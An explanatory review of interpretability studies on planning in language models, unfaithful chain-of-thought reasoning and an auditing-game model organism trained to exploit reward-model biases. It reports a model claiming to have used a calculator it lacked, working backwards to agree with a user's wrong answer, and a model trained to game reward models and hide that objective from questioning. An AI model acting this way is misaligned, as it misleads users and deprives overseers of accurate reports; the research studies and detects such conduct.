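A sceptic could say that injecting a "rabbit" feature only raises the probability of the word "rabbit". On this view, the model eventually writes the word and the line stops there, so it looks as though the model had planned the ending.

The results for different positions count against the simplest version of this, in which the feature merely promotes its own word. If that were true, injecting the feature close to the end of the line should work at least as well as injecting it at the line break, but it had no effect there. The model also wrote the rest of the line before "rabbit" instead of producing the word as soon as it could.

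The words before the last one are better evidence of planning. If the injection only affected the choice of the last word, the rest of the line should have stayed the same. But in the moon poem, where the original line was "Illuminating the peaceful night", the model also replaced "the peaceful" with a description of a path and a lone white animal on it.

But these changes leave two possibilities open. One is that the words change through association. Texts about rabbits contain words like "white" and "hop", so a feature for rabbits would make those words more likely even if the model were not leading up to anything. The switch away from "like a" is harder to explain this way, since comparisons have no special connection with rabbits. The other possibility is that the words change without preparing for the new ending. After a first line about a bot named Claude, the "green" injection produced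 "who tried to be helpful and green", in which "helpful and" does nothing to prepare for "green".

Evidence of planning should show both that the intermediate words change and that the new words make the planned word easier to reach. Testing the second point requires many poems and a way to score them.

### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Before turning to couplets, they used three tasks in which a content word determines the form of the word before it:

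- "a" or "an" before an English noun (458 descriptions of professions and objects)
- "is" or "are" before a number (360 subtraction problems about animals)
- "el" or "la" before a Spanish noun (411 descriptions)

The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. On the number task, the small models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number but did not use it to choose the verb, so a model can have the information it needs to plan without planning.

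As described earlier, steering the features for the coming noun changed the article. To check whether any strong disturbance would do the same, the researchers changed an equal number of randomly chosen features that were active at the same position. Switching these off occasionally hurt performance, but boosting them never produced the improvement that boosting the noun features did.

The second control tests whether "accountant" features promote the token "an" directly because the two vectors happen to point in similar directions. The researchers changed the noun features while freezing all other features, so the change could not act through them. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the noun features hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an", as one would expect if the model uses the noun to work out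 the article.

On the Spanish task, no model got "la" right more than about 60% of the time, and steering had little effect, apparently because few planning features were active. Those that were active responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. A small test in Chinese, where the noun determines the measure word before it, worked better. When the researchers swapped the noun features between ten sentences, the largest model switched to the expected measure word in about half the cases.

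Hanna and Ameisen also found a clear case of the sceptic's scenario. They activated features for planned nouns while the models continued sentences from children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. Activating a feature can therefore make a model write a word without preparing for it, which is a reason for caution about the 70% figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

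### Couplets in Qwen-3

The researchers had a larger Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics, so that the test models could not complete them by recalling famous poems. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a rhyming second line about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels count as a rhyme.

Its graphs differed from Claude 3.5 Haiku's. The model wrote most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end, features that respond when a line of poetry is about to finish became active and caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line. From there it picked up features for the rhyming sound, such as "-ayed", which led it to a word like "laid".

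Hanna and Ameisen tested for forward planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosting those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The largest model then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time. This is a fairly strong effect, since the model rhymed only 60% of the time without interference.

To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the model's original second line and from its steered second line, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it filled in each missing word. If the steered line was better preparation for that rhyme, the model should have found the rhyme more often after the steered line than after the original. It found the rhyme about equally often after both.

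Steering changed the intermediate words in the larger models, where steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than random sampling would explain. But these changes didn't measurably help with the new rhyme. The same could be true of Haiku, since the Haiku study's evidence that the new words prepare for the planned one comes from particular graphs and example lines.

The test may miss weak preparation, because the steering stays on while the model chooses the last word and may be enough to produce the rhyme whatever comes before it. Results for the two largest models did lean slightly toward planning. Some of their graphs also contained features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in ordinary stories, at most 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding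 words to fit it.

### A test that found preparation

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method that needs no transcoder. They studied 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations over lines with each ending and took the difference between the two averages. They then added 1.5 times that difference to the model's activations at a single token near the end of the first line.

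The researchers test for preparation by removing the first line, a method they call regeneration. For example, one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". The researchers deleted "trick" and gave the model the rest of that line on its own, so only those words could make it more likely to choose a rhyme for "brick". Every model picked a word with the right rhyme more often than chance.

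A shared topic could produce some of this effect. If a first line about the sea ends in "sea", the second line will probably mention the sea too, and its natural last words may happen to rhyme. But topic can hardly explain why lines that the models wrote under steering led to the new rhyme at close to the normal rate, since those lines followed first lines written for a different rhyme.

This test is more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's, because neither the first line nor steering can supply the rhyme. It is also easier to pass, because a line passes if its last few words set up the rhyme, as "bathed in golden" sets up "light", even if the model improvised everything before them. In Gemma-2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme information into the second line. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout, but they usually make a significant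 difference only towards the end of the second. The two studies are therefore compatible if these models prepare a rhyme a few words in advance and rarely plan a whole line around it.

Maar and colleagues also steered models' answers to questions. In all 23 models, steering the answer from "eye" towards "heart" made the model write "a" more often and "an" less often. For Gemma-3 27B, they added questions such as how many keys are left if there were seven and four were lost. On that question, steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt themselves, the model never went on to write "1", so the steering must have carried information about the number as well as the verb. Across the whole test set, however, steering changed the number in fewer than one case in ten.

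### Where the plan is

In most of the 23 models, rhyme steering was much more effective on the last word of the first line than on the line break. Only Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B responded strongly at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. The difference matters because the last word of the first line is part of the prompt. If researchers make the model's state at "fright" resemble its state at "fear", the model will later attend to that state and produce a rhyme for "fear", even if it hasn't selected "appear" or any other word in advance.

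In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined this directly in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the last word of the couplet. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the rhyme considerably better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. But in ordinary text, they predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies.

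They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a prompt that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3 27B, up to 63% of completions switched to the new rhyme. In every other model the effect was close to zero, although replacing the activations on the rhyme word worked well in most of them. The probes had found information at the line break that those models did not use there. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is a rough figure, but the gap between Gemma-3 27B and the other models is too large to be explained by the small sample.

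The Qwen-3 couplets are weaker evidence of forward planning because Hanna and Ameisen steered features for a sound at the end of the first line, and the prompt already contained that sound. The features show how the model finds a rhyme, but they need not represent a word it has chosen. The Haiku result is stronger in this respect because the features on the line break represented particular words that were not in the prompt. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two of their models towards particular words, "light" or "night", on a line where both would rhyme. They could shift the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3 27B, and they suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

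A replication attempt on two small models shows how easy it is to mistake an ordinary next-word effect for planning. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) used CLTs for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B to inject features for alternative rhymes at each position of a prompt. In one Gemma example, the probability of the word "around" rose from almost zero to 46%, but only when the injection was at the last token of the prompt. The rhyming word comes right after that token, so there are no words in between for a plan to shape, and the injection may only be promoting the next word. The first version of the paper called this position the planning site. A correction in July 2026 renamed it and reported that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models.

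### The same couplet without a plan

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The couplet rhymes, but the researchers found no sign that the model had planned it. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the very end of the line, where features for sounds and features for compulsion (as in "had to grab") combined to select the word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

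Nainani and colleagues count a feature as planning only if it promotes a token that appears later in the output. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token. They applied these criteria to 60 short Python problems that the model could solve. They classified 13 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36.

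In one planned solution, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. After writing the name of the list, it added a comma, which allowed it to add an instruction to sort by element 1 (the second element, since Python counts from 0). When the researchers suppressed features that promote "1", the model closed the bracket instead of adding the comma, and the program failed its test.

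These criteria may be too easy to meet in code. Once an intervention makes the model continue a program differently, most of the original later tokens will disappear whether or not the suppressed feature represented them. The classification then depends heavily on the requirement that the feature promotes the later token, and the researchers acknowledge that some features met it even though only one of their ten most promoted tokens was related to the task. They did exclude cases in which steering produced nonsense or the later token already appeared in the prompt.

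The base model, which had not gone through instruction tuning, provides more convincing evidence. It solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On one of the problems it failed, it had features both for the "2" in the correct formula and for a minus sign from a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. This is stronger evidence than an intervention that breaks a program, because a repair is less likely to happen by accident.

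### What each result supports

These results concern the first three of the five claims set out at the start: reading a future output, causing it, and shaping the words that lead up to it.

Some evidence shows only that future words can be read from a model's activations. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences describes the newer model Claude Opus 4.6 as planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". That description alone would not show that the model used the plan. Future words can also be readable simply because neighbouring predictions tend to need similar information. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that probes predicting up to five tokens ahead in Gemma-2 relied more on features that help with the current token than on features that the model computes for later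 use.

The steering studies support more, though not equally:

| Study | Models and task | Causes the later output? | Shapes the words before it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | yes, a specific word | yes, in individual examples |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 14B, articles and verbs | yes | yes, one word ahead |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 14B, couplets | yes, a rhyming sound | no clear evidence |
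| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, couplets | yes, a rhyming sound | yes, perhaps only near the end |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, couplets | at the line break, only in Gemma-3 27B | not tested |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B, carrot couplet | only as the next word | no |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B, Python | in 13 of 60 problems | in the same 13 |
| Jacopin | two small models, rhymes | only as the next word | no words in between |

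The open models in these studies are small by current standards, and planning generally increased with size. Hanna and Ameisen add that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning, because if a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies the "an" anyway. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own earlier outputs, so this kind of training may encourage more planning. The weak results for Qwen-3 are therefore poor evidence that much larger models don't plan whole lines.

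A model could plan every line of every poem without having a lasting objective. The planning mechanisms found so far are specific to their tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning whether to write "a" or "an" works differently from finding a rhyme in Qwen-3, and the attention heads that carry rhymes in Gemma-2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. These results give no sign of a general planner that could pursue a longer-term goal.

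The plan in the carrot couplet was also very short-lived, since the "rabbit" features were active on only one token. The need for a rhyme came from the user's request. When researchers suppressed those features, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about a habit instead of mentioning a rabbit in some other way.

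## What did the cosine example show about motivated reasoning?

In the carrot couplet, the word the model had picked for the end of a line shaped the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in arithmetic, where it matters more because readers take the early steps of a calculation as reasons for the result. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku three problems and asked it to think step by step. In each, the model had to find a number, multiply it by 5 and apply the floor function, which rounds down to the nearest whole number.

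| Problem | Answer the user suggested | What the model wrote | What the graph contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| floor(5 × √0.64) | 4 | √0.64 = 0.8, so the answer is 4 | features for computing the square root of 64 |
| floor(5 × cos(23423)) | none | a calculator gives −0.8939, so the answer is −5 | only signs of a guess |
| floor(5 × cos(23423)) | 4 | cos(23423) ≈ 0.8, so the answer is 4 | features for dividing 4 by 5 |

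In all three answers the first digit after the decimal point was 8, and the researchers made a graph for that digit each time.

For the square root, the graph matches the written step. Features for 64 and for square roots activate features for "√64 is 8", which promote the digit 8.

The cosine is much harder. An angle of 23423 radians is 3,727 full turns plus a remainder, and the model would have to work out that remainder accurately to find the cosine, which is about 0.755. The correct answer to both cosine problems is therefore 3. When the user suggested no answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning the model made up an answer without regard for the truth.

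They can't rule out a computation that their method missed. For example, the model may have learned that cosines of arbitrary angles tend to be close to 1 or −1. For a random angle, the cosine is at least 0.8 in size about 41% of the time, compared with 20% if every value were equally likely. A model that had learned only this would improve its odds by guessing 8 or 9 as the first decimal digit.

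### Working backwards from 4

In the third problem, the model had already written that it would multiply the cosine by 5 before it gave a value for the cosine. To reach the user's answer of 4, that value had to be 4/5, or 0.8. The graph shows this division. Features for "4" come from the user's suggestion, and features for "5" come from both the problem and the model's sentence about multiplying. Together they activate features for "4/5 is 0.8", which promote the digit 8. The model then multiplied 0.8 by 5, got 4, and told the user that this confirmed their calculation.

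Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing each of the five groups of features in the original model, setting them to −5 times their normal values. The probability of the digit 8 fell from 67% to 9% or less every time. In three of the five experiments, the most likely digit became 4. These features matter for the answer, but interventions this strong could disrupt a calculation in many ways.

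A simpler test is more convincing. The researchers changed the answer that the user claimed to have found:

| Suggested answer | Value given for cos(23423) | Final answer | Final answer to the square root problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |

The invented cosine is always the suggested answer divided by 5. The model might have guessed 0.8 anyway, but it would be a strange coincidence if its guesses followed the suggestion all the way down to 0.2. The pattern also rules out the possibility that the model guessed a cosine freely and fudged only the final step to agree with the user.

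When the user suggested 3, the model's final answer was correct, but its value for the cosine was still wrong. An auditor who checked only final answers would have marked this response as fine.

On the square root problem, the model always computed 0.8 and answered 4, whatever the user suggested. Its text was again partly inaccurate. When the user suggested 2 or 3, the model wrongly wrote that its original calculation had been incorrect, then gave the same answer again.

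Testing the model with different suggested answers requires no access to its internals, and the pattern in its responses is enough to suggest division by 5. The graph let researchers identify the mechanism from a single response and predict what would happen when the suggestion changed. It would be more useful when nobody had thought to vary the right part of the prompt.

### What "motivated" means here

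Lindsey and colleagues call the third response motivated reasoning because the model tailored its steps to arrive at the suggested answer. The term usually also implies a motive, such as wanting to please someone, which the graph doesn't show. The graph contains two numbers and a division, and the same division would be honest if the user had asked which cosine would make the answer 4. The response is misleading because the model presents 0.8 as the value of the cosine and the result as independent confirmation of the suggested answer.

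*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes the argument as "designed to agree with the user". The model agreed with the user, but the graph doesn't show that agreement was the aim. The model could have learned from worked solutions in its training text that the steps should lead to the stated answer, and applied this habit where it had no better way to choose a number.

The square root problem is evidence against a strong desire to please, since the model told the same kind of user that the answer was "4, not 1". The model could still have a weaker desire that affects its answer only when it can't compute one. Researchers could test this by having the user say that a rival got 4 and that they hope the rival is wrong. A model trying to please this user should avoid 4, while a model that fills gaps with whatever answer is available should still write 0.8.

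To deceive the user, the model would also have to represent that it doesn't know the cosine, and write 0.8 partly because the user will believe it. No features in the published graph play either role.

In terms of the five claims, the example is good evidence that a target can shape the steps leading up to it. But the user supplied this target, and nothing suggests that it lasted beyond one calculation.

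The researchers acknowledge that the exercise was much easier than auditing a model without knowing what to look for, because the prompts were artificial and they had a clear guess about what they would find. They also could not explain why the model used the user's suggestion. They conjecture that features for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for using hints might be involved, but their graphs do not trace why attention went to the user's answer, which is the part of the mechanism most relevant to a motive.

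### Signs of a hint in other models

The cosine response went wrong at a single invented number. *Thought Branches* suggests that in longer reasoning a hint may act as a subtle bias that accumulates mostly silently, so there may be no single step to find. Other researchers have therefore looked for signs of a hint across many questions, mostly with probes.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt's formatting. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway. They then trained probes to distinguish motivated from aligned responses, using only responses whose written reasoning did not mention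 the hint.

Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the full text and an explanation of how the hint had been inserted. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. In a harder version of the early test, which included responses that resisted the hint, these probes had an AUC between 65% and 82%. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

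These results fit the idea that the model settles on the hinted answer early and then writes a justification. But an early probe could also succeed by detecting that the question is hard. Models probably follow hints more often when they can't answer the question themselves, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the cosine. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features cause the motivated reasoning.

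They also trained probes to recover which option the hint had pointed to. In one setting with Qwen, the probes' accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and 95% near the end. The model may return to the hint as it approaches its answer. But for Qwen and Gemma, the probes were also accurate when the final answer did not follow the hint, so their accuracy doesn't show that the model used the hint.

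Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide causal evidence from tasks without hints in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They gave five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models yes-or-no tasks and trained probes on the last token before the reasoning began. On most tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9. The probes did worse on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where written reasoning improved the models' accuracy most, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

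The researchers then steered the models along the probe's direction while they reasoned. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions. In some cases the model's reasoning included a false claim that supported the new answer. For example, one model, steered towards calling a sentence about sport plausible, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. No user had suggested an answer, so pleasing a user can't be the only reason a model changes its premises to fit a conclusion. However, the steering continued throughout the reasoning, so it may have produced the false premise directly rather than by first fixing the conclusion.

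Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out a hint is enough to make reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it is not. The cosine example shows that mentioning a hint is not enough to make reasoning faithful either. The model mentioned the user's calculation but presented it as something it had confirmed, so a check that only looks for the hint in the text could wrongly pass the response as faithful.

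### Turning circuit tracing into a detector

Reading graphs by hand is too slow for checking thousands of responses. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, automated the process in a detector called CIE-Scorer, which they published in May 2026. It works in four steps:

1. In each sentence of the written reasoning, select a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
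2. Build a small attribution graph for the sentence, using only those tokens.
3. Convert the graph into a vector with a neural network, and make a second vector from the model's average activations over the whole sentence.
4. Link the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of vector, and measure the distance s between the networks.

The distance is large if the vectors don't match or if the sentences are connected differently. Human annotators had labeled each response as faithful (y = 0) or unfaithful (y = 1), and training minimises the average of

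L = (1 − y) · s + y · max(0, m − s)

For a faithful response, the loss is s, so training pulls the two networks together. For an unfaithful one, training pushes them apart until the distance between them reaches a margin m. The detector therefore learns which mismatches go with the label "unfaithful", rather than looking for a particular mechanism such as division by 5.

Shen and colleagues tested CIE-Scorer on responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of reasoning with human labels. They compared it with 11 other methods. These included random guessing, tests that alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes, a language model acting as judge, and CRV, an earlier detector that traces every token. The table gives accuracy and then F1, both in percent:

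| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Language model judge | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0 / 60.8 | 52.9 / 59.4 | ran out of memory |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0 / 71.5 | 61.1 / 67.3 | 68.0 / 66.7 |
| Algebra | 77.0 / 72.8 | 73.7 / 70.3 | 63.0 / 62.8 |
| Biomedicine | 78.0 / 79.7 | 70.2 / 69.2 | ran out of memory |

CIE-Scorer scored highest on every set of questions, but its F1 was only 1.4 to 4.2 points above that of the best alternative. The paper reports a 5.4-point lead in accuracy on algebra, but this leaves out the judge's score. With the judge included, the lead is 3.3 points. Detectors trained on other subjects transferred poorly to algebra, the set closest to the cosine problem.

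None of the 11 alternatives was a probe on the model's activations, and every reported variant of CIE-Scorer used attribution graphs in some form. A probe like Mirtaheri and Belkin's might have done as well with much less computation, so the results do not establish that circuit tracing is responsible for the detector's performance.

The benchmark is also a problem, because its unfaithfulness labels overlap with wrong answers. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that 69% of the responses labeled unfaithful also had wrong answers. Predicting the label only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUC of 0.70, which matched or beat every automatic measure they tried. Only a language model judge did better, at 0.78, and its AUC was 0.83 among correct answers but 0.68 among wrong ones.

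They did not test CIE-Scorer, but the same concern applies to it. Earlier work had used the structure of attribution graphs to detect incorrect reasoning, and Shen and colleagues do not report results separately for right and wrong answers, so some of CIE-Scorer's success could come from recognising mistakes. The labels also depend on what annotators could see in the text. If a model took an answer from a hint and then wrote a flawless derivation of it, the annotators would probably have called the derivation faithful, and a detector that flagged it as unfaithful would be marked wrong.

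Lindsey and colleagues had hoped that some internal signature of unfaithful reasoning might hold across prompts, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Angdembay and colleagues trained linear probes to detect unfaithful reasoning in two models. The probes worked among wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B but among correct answers in Qwen-2.5-7B, and the two kinds of answer shared no direction. Probes trained on staged examples, in which they had told models to choose an answer first and justify it afterwards, did not work on responses that people had labeled unfaithful. Probes trained on answers that had changed because of an unmentioned hint did work on those responses, but only for some models and sources of questions.

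## What did the graphs show in a model trained to please reward models?

In the cosine example, the target came from the user and lasted for one calculation. To study a target that persists across conversations, researchers need a model they know has one. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) made such a model from Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It is a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test detection methods on it. Lindsey and colleagues then used attribution graphs to trace how the flaw produces particular responses.

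Reward models imitate human ratings, but they make mistakes. A language model that knows about these mistakes could learn to aim for high scores instead of the good answers the scores are meant to measure. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that does whatever it believes reward models rate highly, even when it knows users would not want that.

### Building the model

They invented 52 biases that reward models might have. They trained the model to exploit 47 of them and held out the other five, so that they could check whether it would exploit those without any training to do so. Six of the biases matter most for what follows:

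| Supposed bias of reward models | Trained or held out |
|---|---|
| They prefer recipes that contain chocolate | trained |
| They prefer answers about politics that urge the user to vote | trained |
| They give very low scores to admissions that flawed training affected a model's behaviour | trained |
| They prefer poems followed by an extra rhyme about the task | held out |
| They prefer answers about law that urge the user to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime | held out |
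| They penalize mentions of climate change in answers about the environment | held out |

The training had three stages:

1. Another model wrote 522,670 documents, such as news stories, company memos and abstracts, set in a fictional world where an Oxford study had discovered the 52 biases. The documents stressed that users did not share these preferences. Training on them taught Claude 3.5 Haiku what the biases were. On a multiple-choice quiz, it then gave the correct answers an average probability of 90%, up from 42%.
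2. The researchers instructed this model to maximise its reward-model score and let it plan each response in a hidden scratchpad. They deleted the instructions and the scratchpads, then trained the model to imitate the remaining 74,177 responses. They had filtered out responses to which any of the held-out biases could have applied.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model earned points for each trained bias it exploited and lost many points for mentioning the biases. A quarter of the prompts were attempts by another model to extract a confession.

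The third stage was needed to hide the objective. After the second stage, the model was fairly open about it. When the researchers asked why it sometimes named Python variables in an unusual style, 23% of its responses mentioned reward-model biases. On new prompts designed to extract a confession, reinforcement learning reduced the share of responses that discussed the biases from 39% to 3%.

To measure how far the behaviour had spread, the researchers took ordinary chat queries and calculated how often the model applied a bias when it had the opportunity:

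| Stage | Trained biases | Held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates are above zero because some of these behaviours are normal, such as including chocolate in some recipes. The important result is the rise from 17% to 45% on biases the model had only read about. When the researchers repeated the training without the documents, the rate on those biases reached only 20%, so most of the rise depended on what the documents had taught the model.

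The researchers found that a few examples of held-out biases had slipped into the imitation data, so they trained another version without the imitation stage. That version also came to exploit held-out biases more often. This result isn't fully conclusive, because reinforcement learning could still have rewarded a response that happened to apply a held-out bias together with a trained one.

In a second test, the model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models had a new preference, such as for blocks of code. It then answered a question about a different article. For comparison, the researchers used articles that attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English. Before the second stage of training, it made almost no difference whose preference it was. Afterwards, the model was more likely to follow the preference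 if it belonged to reward models. The difference also grew in the version that had never seen the documents, though by less on average, and the researchers could not explain why.

Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including ones it did not encounter in training. Under this definition, the model need not represent the objective internally. The fourth of the five claims set out at the start is stronger because it requires one internal state that steers many behaviours towards the same end. Behavioural tests alone can't establish that, so the circuit study could add evidence they lacked.

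### Features for the biases

Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model, a third as many as they used for the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku. The training text was pretraining data, including the fictional documents, with no dialogues and no examples of the model exploiting a bias.

In this kind of text, one feature was active almost only on passages about the Oxford study or the biases it described. The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, formatted as dialogues between a human and an assistant, and the feature was active in all 100. Without the dialogue formatting, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. This exception makes sense because one of the biases is about poems.

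They found five more features that seemed related to the biases, although the passages on which these were most active were harder to interpret:

| Feature | Active in dialogues | Active without dialogue formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Main bias feature | 100% | 1% |
| Second | 100% | 0% |
| Third | 19% | 1% |
| Fourth | 68% | 0% |
| Fifth | 92% | 0% |
| Sixth | 100% | 3% |

The researchers did not expect the bias features to be active in conversations where no bias was relevant. They think fine-tuning most likely linked the concept of reward-model biases to the assistant character, because this was the simplest way for the model to learn to exploit the biases. They suggest that auditors could look for a model's most ingrained characteristics among the features that are active whenever it plays the assistant.

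Such a search would also turn up many other features. Marks and colleagues tried something similar with a sparse autoencoder, looking at the token that starts the assistant's turn. On 100 everyday queries, 83 features were active more than 90% of the time, and only two of them were about reward-model biases. Constant activity is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents an objective, since most constantly active features presumably represent ordinary facts about being an assistant.

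The circuit study also did not test whether graphs can uncover an unknown objective. Lindsey knew what to look for because he had already found a bias feature with sparse autoencoders during a blind audit of the model.

### The extra poem

The first graph was based on a conversation in which a user asked for a one-line poem. The model wrote one about roses, then added a four-line rhyme about the pleasure of writing it. It added a rhyme of this kind in about 85% of sampled responses.

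In the graph for "And", the first word of the added rhyme, the bias features received most of their input from features for the dialogue format and for AI. The bias features and features for poetry together activated several groups of features for adding something to a text that already seemed finished. Two of these groups promoted the words "And now".

When the researchers inhibited the bias features, the probability of an added rhyme fell from about 48% to about 12%, a drop of about 36 percentage points. The baseline for this intervention is the 48%, not the 85% found by sampling the model's responses without any intervention.

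### The law schools

In the second conversation, a user asked for top law schools. The model listed five and praised them, then started a new paragraph and reminded the user to call 9-1-1 if they ever witnessed a crime.

The researchers sampled 50 continuations from the start of that last paragraph. The model mentioned 9-1-1 in 42% of them and encouraged the user to vote in 56%. The 9-1-1 bias was held out, while the voting bias was among the 47 that the model had practised, although the documents had linked it to politics, not law.

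In the graph for the first word of the paragraph, the bias features and a group of law-related features together activated features that promote openings such as "remember" and "by the way". They also activated features for reporting emergencies to the authorities and for civic engagement, which match the two kinds of advice. Inhibiting the bias features reduced mentions of 9-1-1 from 42% to 6% and encouragement to vote from 56% to 0%.

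This effect is larger than in the poem, and it covers a trained and a held-out behaviour at once. But the samples began after the model had finished answering the question and started another paragraph, so the model was already likely to add something. The percentages measure what it added at that point, not how often it gives this advice when someone asks about law schools.

### Chocolate soup

In the third conversation, a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, in one word, and the model answered "Chocolate". It had practised this bias many times. In the graph, the bias features weakly promoted "chocolate", both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Most of the support came from features unrelated to reward models or chocolate, such as those for herbs and aromatics. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a "hardwired" tendency to mention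 chocolate whenever food came up.

Even so, negatively steering the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A weak path can decide the outcome when two answers are close, so we can't infer from the changed answer how much of the support for "chocolate" came through the bias features.

The chocolate graph is perhaps the most informative of the three, because it shows both a general mechanism for exploiting biases and a specific habit that works without it. Permanently removing the bias features might stop the model from adding rhymes to poems, but it might still add chocolate to many recipes.

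### Did the documents create the feature?

The CLT could learn a feature for the Oxford study only because its training data contained documents about it. Perhaps the feature's neat label comes from those documents, and the model's activity in conversations has little to do with reward models.

The steering results count against this. When the researchers inhibited the features in the original model, its behaviour changed as their label would suggest. The CLT's training data also contained no dialogues, so it could not have learned that this feature should be active in them. Inhibiting the feature suppressed rhymes about poems and advice about 9-1-1. A CLT could respond unreliably to a format missing from its training data, but that would not explain this suppression.

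A public replication on Llama 3.3 70B supports the same conclusion. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, used a sparse autoencoder that was not trained on the fictional documents and still found a feature that was active where the model exploited various biases. In the original Llama, though, this feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so nobody could have learned from its usual meaning that the model was trying to please reward models.

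The worry is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that the method would detect other models' objectives than to explain this model differently. If an objective arose by accident in training, the training data would probably not include half a million documents describing it. A CLT might then have no feature that is so easy to label, or might split the objective among features that look unrelated.

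### Could it be a set of habits?

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a post summarising the paper of the same name, argues that the model learned a common aim rather than 47 separate habits, because nothing links the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that reward models like them. If so, only that knowledge could explain why the model exploits biases it never practised.

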